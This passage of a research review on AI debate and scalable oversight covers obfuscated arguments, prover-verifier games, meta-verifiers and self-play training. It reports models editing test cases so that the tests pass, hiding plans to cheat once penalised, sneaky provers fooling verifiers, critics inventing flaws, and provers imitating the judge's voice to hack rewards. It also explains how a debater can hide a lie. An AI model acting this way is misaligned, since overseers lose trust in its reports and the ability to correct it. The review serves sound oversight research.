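Some of the most valuable arguments may be as long as a model's training data, since explaining its learned shortcuts in human-readable form might take that much text. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could verify with that power. In complexity terms, this confines debate to MA, the class of problems for which a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify a written proof, rather than PSPACE, the class given by the 2018 theorem.

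### Machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover write proofs of its mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and debate the remaining subclaims. If the calculation in the example of the 99 studies came with a Lean proof, a liar could no longer hide an error there, and ρ would fall from 4.9 back to 3.9. A thousand-step proof would then take the judge no more work than a short one.

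Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. Lean can verify that a statistical method works under certain assumptions, but it can't check whether the data meet them. The physics questions in Barnes and Christiano's experiments also combine parts that can be checked formally with parts that can't. In a problem about icebergs, a computer could check the algebra, but a debater also has to identify all the relevant forces, and leaving one out can make every later step wrong.

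Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into two groups, those that depend precisely on each subclaim and those that don't. Lean would help most if the fragile parts of real arguments were usually the mathematical ones, but the iceberg problem suggests they won't always be.

### What nobody has counted

No dataset or human study in this work measures how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano's argument trees show that honest arguments can be large and fragile, but the trees cover only a few physics questions. Barnes now thinks the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

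Barnes is also less sure that dishonest debaters can obfuscate any claim. In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserting both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and the debater doesn't know which. Repeating this for each assertion spreads the doubt over as many steps as the debater wants. Barnes considers it plausible that the general version fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. If so, fewer honest arguments would have a dishonest counterpart.

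Pfau proposes a test that uses "proof advice" questions. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge can't and has to decide whether that proof uses theorem Y. A correct proof of X doesn't settle this, because a dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof that uses unusual techniques. The honest debater has to argue about which approach is clear or natural, as a researcher would when advising a colleague. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here, which makes these questions a demanding test of whether stable arguments exist.

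Irving hopes to run more experiments with human participants and to build datasets for studying obfuscated arguments. He thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment that only looks for a statistically significant gain over a baseline needs many examples, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Flaws are harder to hide in shallow debates.

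## Supervising the decompositions and the estimates

Even if a true claim has a stable argument, the prover has to find it, and a debate gives the prover very little to learn from. In a three-round debate with 99 subclaims per claim, the prover answers 297 subclaims and the judge rules on one of them. A prover that loses may have chosen irrelevant subclaims, answered one of them wrongly or defended the wrong answer from the start, and the verdict doesn't show which. Developers could give the prover more feedback by labelling parts of the debate other than the final claim.

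### Who has to find the decomposition

Debate draws on factored cognition, the idea that people can settle hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. In a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah distinguishes two forms of this hypothesis:

- **Strong form:** for any question, a person can either answer it directly or break it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly.
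- **Weak form:** for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of decompositions that a person can check. The person can verify the answer at each endpoint, and can verify at each branching point that the answer follows from the answers below it. The person also never approves a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

The strong form requires a person to find the tree, while the weak form only requires them to recognise it, just as many students can follow every line of a proof they could never have written.

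Iterated amplification, a related training method, needs the strong form because the model learns from decompositions that people perform. Debate needs only the weak form because the debaters do the search. But Shah says debate therefore has to assume that the debaters are powerful enough to find the whole tree, or equivalently that training finds the equilibrium of the game.

Supervision returns part of the search to people. If they write example decompositions for every kind of question, the method again depends on the strong form. If they only mark the prover's decompositions as good or bad, the weak form is enough, but the prover still has to produce a good decomposition before anyone can reward it.

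### What a developer can label

Each kind of label could help with a different condition of the theorems.

| What the label covers | Who supplies it | Condition it could help to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A whole decomposition, used as a demonstration | An expert, or a program that can construct an honest argument | The prover can find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer |
| A single step, marked valid or invalid | A human judge | Correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim |
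| A subclaim, marked true or false | Anyone who already knows the answer | The estimator is close to its best reply |
| A subclaim in a formal language | A program | Verdicts on the final claims are correct |
| A criticism, marked real or invented | An expert, or a second AI critic | The opponent's objections point to real flaws |

### Learning from accepted arguments

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on demonstrations. The paper trains a model to answer a question and then convince a verifier, a short hand-written program that provably rejects wrong answers. In transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own exchanges and learns from those the verifier accepts.

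The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 21 the answer is 3, and one proof is that 3 = 3 × 21 − 2 × 30. Any number that divides both inputs and equals such a combination of them must be their greatest common divisor, so the verifier can check the answer using only simple arithmetic. Amit and colleagues trained a model with 6.3 million parameters and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

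| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Accepted transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model that learned from accepted transcripts nearly always gave the correct answer but could prove it only 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap slowly, over four million iterations. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the transcripts nearly closed it in 100,000 iterations. The model writes out these steps, and a simple filter removes them before the proof goes to the verifier. This suggests that demonstrations for debate should show how an expert arrived at a decomposition as well as the decomposition itself.

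Demonstrations can also make reinforcement learning possible. Amit and colleagues point out that their reinforcement learning method needs a model that already produces accepted proofs reasonably often. If a prover produces an accepted proof once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts contains none 99.2% of the time.

They prove that transcript learning converges under certain conditions. Let A(θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ reproduces the demonstrated transcript exactly. Training climbs the gradient of A(θ), which is never larger than the model's chance of convincing the verifier. The theorem assumes that:

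- A(θ) is concave, so training can't get stuck on a lower peak.
- The model's logits, the scores from which it computes word probabilities, change at a rate of at most L as the parameters change.
- Some parameters of size at most B give a model that convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

Training on O(C²B²L²/ε²) transcripts then gives a model whose expected probability of convincing the verifier is at least 1 − ε. Doubling the length of the prover's messages quadruples the bound on the number of transcripts. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity generally does not hold for neural networks, and they leave the convergence of their reinforcement learning method to future work.

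Exact reproduction is also a poor measure when a claim has many good arguments. If experts choose at random among ten equally good decompositions, even a perfect prover reproduces the demonstrated one at most 10% of the time. This is less of a problem for proofs about common divisors, which are much more uniform than arguments about a ship's captain or a pull request.

Systems that prove theorems in Lean now use a similar approach on a larger scale. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a loop in which a model attempts many proofs, keeps the correct ones along with its reasoning, and trains on them. The model can generate its own demonstrations because Lean reliably identifies the correct proofs. But someone has to judge each step of a decomposition written in ordinary language.

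### Labels on single steps

A step label records whether correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim above them. Such labels would directly address the drifting subclaims in Guan and Hou's experiment. Lightman and colleagues found that models trained with feedback on each step did better on a set of mathematics problems than those given feedback only on outcomes.

The sensitivity-based protocol already needs such checks, and Li and colleagues say its combining rule is still useful if it accepts most obviously valid decompositions. A judge who is unsure about a step can therefore reject it, which makes labelling easier. An honest prover then has to find a clearer decomposition.

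However, valid steps do not prevent obfuscation. In the false argument that x is prime, the intervals cover every possibility at each split, so a careful judge marks every step as valid. These labels don't help anyone find the false subclaim.

A prover could also earn step rewards without making progress. For example, it could split "this pull request is correct" into "this pull request is correct" and "2 + 2 = 4". The step is valid, but the judge may still have to evaluate the original claim. A reward for validity would therefore also need a requirement that subclaims be easier to judge than the claim being split.

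### Training the estimator on known answers

An estimator should learn to report accurate probabilities, and this depends on how the developer scores it. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an estimator sees many similar subclaims, 70% of which are true, and gives each a probability p. Its expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

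The 0.21 is unavoidable, and (p − 0.7)² is the estimator's regret. Scoring by the absolute error |y − p|, where y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, has a different effect.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Lower is better in both columns. The Brier score is lowest at the true probability of 0.7, but the absolute error is lowest at 1. An estimator trained on absolute error would therefore learn to report 1, and a prover could then say "too high" in the last round and gain 0.3 on average.

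Guan and Hou already used the Brier score, so using known answers would change only the labels, which came from a model acting as judge. If such a judge misjudges a random 20% of subclaims, it will label 62% as true in a group where 70% are true. An estimator that learns to report 0.62 for that group is well calibrated to the judge's labels rather than to the truth.

Scoring each subclaim separately also doesn't train the estimator to capture how the subclaims depend on each other, which it must do to give consistent estimates. If it gives each of the ten intervals a probability of 0.9, its average Brier score is the same 0.09 whether it treats the intervals as independent or correctly assumes that exactly one is false. To reward the correct assumption, the developer has to score the estimator's whole joint distribution, for instance by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to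 the true combination of answers. That score is 2.30 if the estimator assumes exactly one interval is false and 3.25 if it assumes independence, where lower is better. But every example then needs answers to all ten subclaims.

Removing small errors takes many labels. If 90% of subclaims of some kind are true, a forecast of 0.9 needs about 144 labelled examples to beat a forecast of 0.8 by two standard errors on average Brier score. It needs about 94,000 to beat a forecast that differs from it by 1/256, which is the payoff for honest play in the running example.

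### A verifier trained against liars

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. In each round, they first used known answers to train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Later verifiers also learned from the solutions of earlier provers.

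The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers and counted the training steps before an attack succeeded. When the verifier used a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it used a thousandth, some attacks succeeded until round 4. The sneaky solutions also became subtler. GPT-4 rated more of their steps as sound but could still find a bad one, so these solutions weren't obfuscated in the sense that matters for debate.

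In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a similar model. The same problem may affect Guan and Hou's estimator, which began as a copy of the prover. Kirchner and colleagues also found that training went worse under a different reward, which put correctness (for the helpful prover) or incorrectness (for the sneaky one) ahead of persuasion. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct. An estimator could learn the same shortcut if its true and false subclaims came from different writers.

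The training also made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and quickly in later rounds. When Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a prover only to give correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors' accuracy fell.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. If debate had a similar tax, the prover would give up correct answers because it couldn't explain them.

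Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They train the first, the solver, only to give correct answers, and then freeze it. The second, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in roughly the original way. The single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may account for much of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

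A debate could divide the work in the same way, with one model choosing the answer and another decomposing it. But Kim and Lee's method needs known answers both to train the verifier and to calculate the translator's reward, which penalises the translator for being especially convincing when the solver is wrong. Without known answers, the translator would learn to defend whatever the solver said.

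### Claims that a program can check

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls training against automatically checkable outcomes the dominant method for the later stages of language model training. In debate, a program could check quotations, calculations and formal proofs, and its verdicts would be far more consistent than a model's. The prover could use the same program to check a claim before making it. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that after brief training, a model encouraged to use the Lean proof checker while working learned to do so on almost every problem.

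Models still learn to exploit automatic checks. Li and colleagues describe AI systems that edited the test cases for their code so that the tests always passed. Some systems that learned to cheat in training later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Program verifiers have a related weakness. They check code against a specification, and useless code can satisfy a specification that requires too little.

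*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* therefore adds an audit of the finished program, which overrides the verifier when they disagree. The audit covers the program and not the model's reasoning, because research by Baker and colleagues suggests that penalising visible plans to cheat can teach a model to hide them. In a debate, a similar audit would check that a formal subclaim means what the prover says it means.

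### A critic for the critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a critic could earn full reward while inventing flaws. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with a language model, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. A score of 1 meant complete, 0.5 meant sound with minor errors, and 0 meant fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier to describe a proof's flaws and predict its score, with the reward

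1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

The reward did not depend on which flaws the verifier described. If a proof deserved a 0, a verifier that predicted 0 earned the full reward of 1 even if it blamed a sound step. In a debate, the judge would then examine that step, find it sound, and side with a dishonest prover.

Shao and colleagues responded by having experts grade the criticisms too. They trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score for its criticism. A correct score with a wholly invented flaw now earned 1 × 0 = 0. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. But training had rewarded the verifier for high meta-verifier ratings, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes.

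The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Apart from a check on formatting, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the predicted score × quality of the self-criticism.

A model with a worthless proof earns up to 0.24 by describing the proof's flaws accurately and nothing by calling it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The scoring therefore encourages the model to admit failure, but more strongly encourages it to fix the proof first.

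Shao and colleagues eventually replaced the human labels with automated ones. For each new proof, they generated many criticisms and had the meta-verifier assess each reported flaw several times. If enough of the criticisms with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score, and if no criticism held up, it received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They used no human labels in the last two rounds of training, and they report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

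Li and colleagues call this a debate-like training method. It is the largest-scale evidence that a critic of the critic can work. Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition and gave them 118 out of 120 points, where the best human score was 90. To find these proofs, the model searched extensively, revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the search reached its limit.

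But the automatic labels would fail on obfuscated arguments. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent checks find it 99.9% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, they nearly always find nothing, and the false proof receives a 1. The meta-verifier can't help, because it only assesses flaws already reported. The procedure works on proofs whose flaws the checks can find, and ordinary debate could handle those too.

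### The circularity objection

All of this supervision comes from tasks where someone could already judge the answers. Amit and colleagues could compute every common divisor, Kirchner and colleagues had the answers to every problem, and Shao and colleagues hired mathematicians who could grade the proofs. Debate is supposed to help where none of this is possible, so labels will be missing where they matter most. A developer who can reliably label the subclaims of a hard question may not need a debate about it. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where reliable answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

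One reply is that a model trained on easy cases may do well on hard ones. Kirchner and colleagues hope for this but did not test it, and they trained on a single dataset. The common-divisor experiment offers a little support, since models that had seen only the first few steps of the calculation also proved answers for many pairs that needed more steps. But their training data included finished proofs for such pairs, so they did not learn from easy questions alone. Shao and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because expert labels on early proofs supported later training without such labels. But all of their problems came from competition mathematics, where experts could check the outcome.

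An estimator has to generalise unusually reliably when a prover can choose its inputs. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to subclaims that look a certain way. That is the right probability for 99% of them, but only 60% of the remaining 1% are true. On the labelled data, the mistake adds 0.0009 to the average Brier score. A prover that steers every debate to that 1% and answers "too high" gains 0.3 on average, about 77 times the honest payoff of 1/256. The developer could label the subclaims that the current prover chooses, much as Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier on new attacks, but those subclaims may be the ones that nobody can label.

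Sometimes the developer can get labels for hard questions by starting from the answer. Amit and colleagues give the example of needing a large prime p and the factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, so one chooses the factors first, multiplies them, adds 1 and tests whether the result is prime. Similarly, a developer could plant a bug in working code and know exactly which subclaim is false. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using their sneaky prover to create flawed solutions for training critics. Amit and colleagues warn, however, that a model may learn the pattern of the construction. A critic that is good at finding planted bugs could still miss naturally occurring ones.

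Another reply is to use the weak form of factored cognition, since checking a decomposition may be easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues report that judging a stated flaw was easier than finding one and took models fewer examples to learn. Practice at checking may also help with finding. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers improved its problem solving, although the labels again came from known solutions.

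How much circularity matters depends on what the labels are for. Poor demonstrations mostly threaten completeness, because a prover that learns from them may fail to find honest arguments but gains no new way to win with a lie. Errors in the estimator's training threaten soundness, because a dishonest prover can exploit them. Step labels also affect soundness, but a judge can reject any doubtful step. It therefore seems safer to use scarce labels for decompositions that people can check than to rely on an estimator trained only on easy subclaims.

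### What the theorems cover

No theorem in this literature shows that these kinds of labels lead two learning debaters to play honestly. The convergence theorem of Amit and colleagues covers only one learner, with a fixed verifier that is already sound. Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee, prove that equilibria of their games have the right properties, but both assume that a correct answer is available for every training problem, and neither proves that training reaches an equilibrium.

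*Verify to Amplify* (2026) comes closer to the changing target that an estimator faces. It studies how a verifier can learn from the feedback of an oracle, a source of correct answers, while the models it checks adapt to it. It also proves a guarantee for learning from labelled transcripts, provided that at least one rule the learner considers fits all the labels. Both results need a source of correct labels. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verification either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker is correct.

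The existing debate theorems still apply in part. Soundness in both recent protocols holds for any prover, so training the prover on demonstrations before the debates begin does not weaken soundness. In prover-estimator debate, a calibrated estimator is a better starting point, but the theorem still requires the estimator to respond well to the prover it faces.

If the debate payoff is supplemented with a bonus for good steps, worth up to b per debate, a prover may give up as much as b of its debate payoff to earn it. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.05, the equilibrium guarantee holds only if the shortfall is no more than about 0.0002, so even a bonus of 0.01 could break it. A bonus that honest arguments always earn in full does no harm, because a dishonest prover cannot earn more. But if labelling errors cause more than about 1 in 500 honest arguments to miss a bonus of 0.1, the expected loss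 exceeds the same limit. A developer could avoid this by using the bonus only early in training, so that the final incentives are those of the original protocol.

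## Changing the training procedure and leaving the game alone

Constraints on the prover and labels for its subclaims both change what a debater must do to earn reward. Another response to a failed run is to keep the rules and change the training procedure. If honesty wins at equilibrium but the trained debaters are not honest, training may not have reached the equilibrium, and a better procedure might. Game theory has procedures that provably approach equilibrium, but their assumptions are hard to meet in debate. Researchers have also trained debaters with some success, and their experiments are the best available evidence of how self-play works in practice.

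### How self-play circles an equilibrium

In a variant of the toy debate from the beginning, the prover has to lie and the opponent can check only one part. The prover puts its false step in part 1 with probability p, and the opponent checks part 1 with probability c. This is matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. At the only equilibrium, p and c are both ½ and the opponent catches half the lies.

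Let a = p − ½ and b = c − ½. The opponent catches the lie with probability

½ + 2ab.

The prover wants to lower this number and the opponent wants to raise it. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, each treating the other as fixed, then a becomes a − 2ηb and b becomes b + 2ηa. Squaring and adding gives

(new a)² + (new b)² = (1 + 4η²)(a² + b²),

so every step takes the pair further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, a prover that starts at p = 0.6 against an evenly mixed opponent swings back and forth in widening arcs. After 80 steps, it puts the false step in part 2 about 98% of the time. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but the players still go round the equilibrium instead of into it.

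Their average behaviour is much better. Each step changes b by 2ηa, so the values of a over T steps sum to the total change in b divided by 2η. That change can't be more than 1 in size, so the average of a is at most 1/(2ηT) in size, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Over the 80 steps above, p averages 0.50 and c averages 0.54. The calculation no longer holds once a probability reaches 0 or 1, but if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the averages still approach the equilibrium.

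A developer who stops training and uses the final model gets one point on the spiral. To use the average, the developer would have to save versions of the model throughout training and pick one at random for each debate. Averaging the saved models' weights isn't equivalent, because a network with averaged weights may not behave like a mixture of the originals.

### No-regret methods and the oracle they need

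The averaging result extends to every zero-sum game in which both players have low regret. Let v be the prover's average payoff over a training run, and let r₁ and r₂ be the average regrets of the prover and the opponent. By the definition of regret, no fixed strategy would have earned the prover more than v + r₁ against the opponent's average behaviour. Likewise, no fixed strategy of the opponent would have held the prover's average behaviour below v − r₂. If both now play their averages, neither can gain more than r₁ + r₂ by changing strategy. (Regret is also a better objective than worst-case loss for debaters who don't know how the judge decides, as Lechner and colleagues show, but here it only measures how well training is going.)

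The obstacle is the number of strategies. If an argument is 500 tokens long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>2,500</sup> possible arguments. Standard no-regret algorithms keep a separate weight for each option, which is infeasible with this many. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that each player has an optimisation oracle, a procedure that searches all the options and returns the best one in a single step.

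A pure oracle returns the option that would have done best against everything the opponent has done so far. Simply following its advice fails because the advice is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent that knows the prover's history can work out where the next false step will be and check that part every time. The prover then never escapes, although either always using part 1 or always using part 2 would have let it escape at least half the time. Cleverer uses of a pure oracle don't solve the problem in general. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound showing that any efficient algorithm relying on such an oracle can have regret proportional to √N, where N is the number of options.

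A smooth oracle adds a random bonus to each option's past total before choosing the highest. Calling it once per round gives an algorithm known as Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, whose expected total regret over T rounds is at most of order

√(T ln N).

The logarithm greatly reduces the number of rounds needed, because ln N is only about 5,760 for the 500-token arguments. Ignoring constant factors, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after about 58 million rounds. Reaching 0.0002, the precision that the prover-estimator theorem needed in the running example, takes about 140 billion. These are worst-case figures for an opponent trying to make the learner fail, and actual training could need far fewer rounds.

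However, the theorem relies on the oracle to solve most of the problem. To answer the false claim that x is prime, the opponent's oracle would have to return the interval that contains a factor, which no practical system can find. The theorem counts that search as one step. It therefore shows how to combine good replies into an equilibrium, but not whether the debaters can find them.

The theorem also covers a game with one fixed table of payoffs. If each option is a single argument, the game is the same question debated repeatedly. To cover a whole training set, each option has to be a policy that specifies an argument for every question. The oracle then has to return the best policy against all past opponents, but training was supposed to find a good policy.

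Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, try to exploit the fact that most possible arguments are nonsense. They assume that each player has a small, unknown set of r good strategies. Whatever the opponent does, a good strategy earns at least 1 and any other strategy earns at most some constant below 1. The best reply to any history must then be a good strategy, so an algorithm can build up a list of good strategies by repeatedly finding best replies.

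They use this list to bound swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret that compares a player's record with the best rule of the form "whenever you played this, play that instead". Low ordinary regret is enough in zero-sum games, but swap regret matters when one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. The algorithm's swap regret is of order √(T r³ ln r), which does not depend on N. Its ordinary regret stays at the usual √(T ln N) even when no such set exists.

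The assumption is reasonable for separating relevant arguments from gibberish, the example Buzaglo and colleagues give. It is much less useful for separating honest arguments from well-hidden lies. An obfuscated argument is fluent and relevant, and it often wins, so it would be in the good set with the honest ones. The algorithm narrows the search to serious arguments but gives honest ones no new advantage. Buzaglo and colleagues leave a version for language models to future work.

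Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment with language models but did not train them, so it provides no evidence about learning. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, with assigned answers and a passage that only the debaters could read. To imitate a smooth oracle, the researchers added noise to the judge's scores before the debaters saw them, sampled the debaters' words more randomly, or did both. Doing both raised the share of correct verdicts, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.045. Since they tried three variants, this is only weak evidence that noise helps in a debate between fixed models.

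### Letting the opponent catch up

Developers can also change how often each player learns. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies trains until it reaches its best reply before each of the prover's steps. At p = 0.6, the best reply is to check part 1 every time. The prover's next step, with the same η as before, brings p down to 0.5. From then on p stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and smaller steps keep it closer to 0.5. The opponent never stops switching between always checking part 1 and always checking part 2.

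Leader-follower training thus brings the leader's final strategy close to equilibrium in this game without averaging its strategies over the training run. That suits debate when the developer wants only the prover's answers. A developer who also wanted a reliable critic in deployment couldn't just keep the last opponent from training.

The advantage of letting the opponent find its best reply before the prover updates is clearer when the prover is again allowed to be honest. Against that best reply, any mixture of the two lies fails at least half the time, while honesty always wins, so every update makes the prover more honest. With simultaneous updates, the opponent may be checking the wrong part when the prover learns, and a lie then earns almost the same reward as an honest argument.

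The order of play matters too. If the opponent commits first to checking part 1, the prover is free to lie in part 2, as in the toy debate. If it commits to choosing the part by coin toss, honesty is again strictly better for the prover. The opponent can safely commit first only to a strategy that works against every prover. The random picks in the sensitivity-based protocol meet this condition, but an estimator adapted to one prover does not, so it has to move after the prover.

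The follower's extra updates help only if they bring it close to its best reply. Guan and Hou updated their estimator five times for every prover update, and the estimator still learned little. In a game with more than two options, each change to the prover may require a completely different reply, and no theorem gives the number of updates a language model needs to find it.

Buhl and colleagues offer one piece of evidence, which they call weak, that the leader-follower solution can feasibly be found. A computer can find the Stackelberg equilibrium of a game written out as a table in time proportional to the table's size. They acknowledge that debate does not fit in a table. With 10<sup>2,500</sup> possible arguments on one side alone, a computer could not read the table even once. They also expect that a model may need very large argument trees to turn what it knows from experience into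 explicit reasoning, which would make the equilibrium slower to reach.

### Training debaters on reading questions

An early attempt to train debaters, in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, produced no significant increase in judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant increase. Two copies of Llama3-8B defended assigned answers to QuALITY questions. The only parts of the text that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could see were the passages the debaters quoted.

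Before self-play began, the researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, because the original model gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time. They also fine-tuned the debaters on transcripts of debates between humans and between GPT-4 models. During self-play, the model being trained wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the debate continued from both. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between pairs of outputs, made the model more likely to produce the speech that led to higher judge confidence.

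Each of the two rounds added 7,512 comparisons. The second round restarted from the fine-tuned model and trained on the comparisons from both rounds. Training on the whole history resembles what an optimisation oracle does, though the researchers did not present it as a no-regret method.

On 433 hard questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the models from before self-play. In the consultancy baselines, a model argues for one answer without an opponent, and training it to persuade the judge did not improve the judge's accuracy.

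| What the judge read | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge compare two cases. Answering the other side's arguments added at most 2 points, and debates with only one turn, where no one could reply, gave equally accurate verdicts. Training led the debaters to quote 96% more words from the passage and the consultants to quote fewer. But recursive debate depends on an opponent that finds the weak step in an argument, and these debaters showed little sign of having learned this.

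### Training debaters on mathematics

Debaters in the reading experiment were assigned their answers, so training could not teach them to choose better ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the prover choose its own answer. Their baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward is an AI judge's opinion of an answer. The answering model tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking. The researchers tested whether a critic would prevent this.

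The prover solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles under different prompts. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The prover's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Known answers were used only to measure results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

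| Source of the prover's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a criticism | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the known one | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect rewards. The 2-point gain is less certain than its reported 99.87% probability suggests, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

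The behaviour after the peak matters more, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. Without a critic, the prover's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The prover learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, tricks of this kind did not take hold, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

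Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by playing provers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. In a cycle like the one in matching pennies, each player would keep gaining against slightly older opponents throughout training. Instead, the prover's gains became inconsistent after about 40% of training and the critic's after about 25%, which suggests that both had stopped improving. The test could miss a cycle too slow or too small to stand out from the noise.

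### What made the mathematics runs work

Some changes concerned only the optimiser. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two players stable. For each problem, they picked one turn at random, generated several versions of it from the same preceding debate, and trained on the differences in reward. This isolates the effect of a single turn, which helps identify which part of a debate led to the verdict. They trained both roles at the same time instead of giving the critic extra updates.

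The most important change was a rule limiting the length of criticisms. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. They also point out that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

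This only partly supports the view that the rules are good enough. In the unrestricted game, training succeeded in finding the critic a highly rewarded strategy, but that strategy was verbosity, and a better optimiser would have found it sooner.

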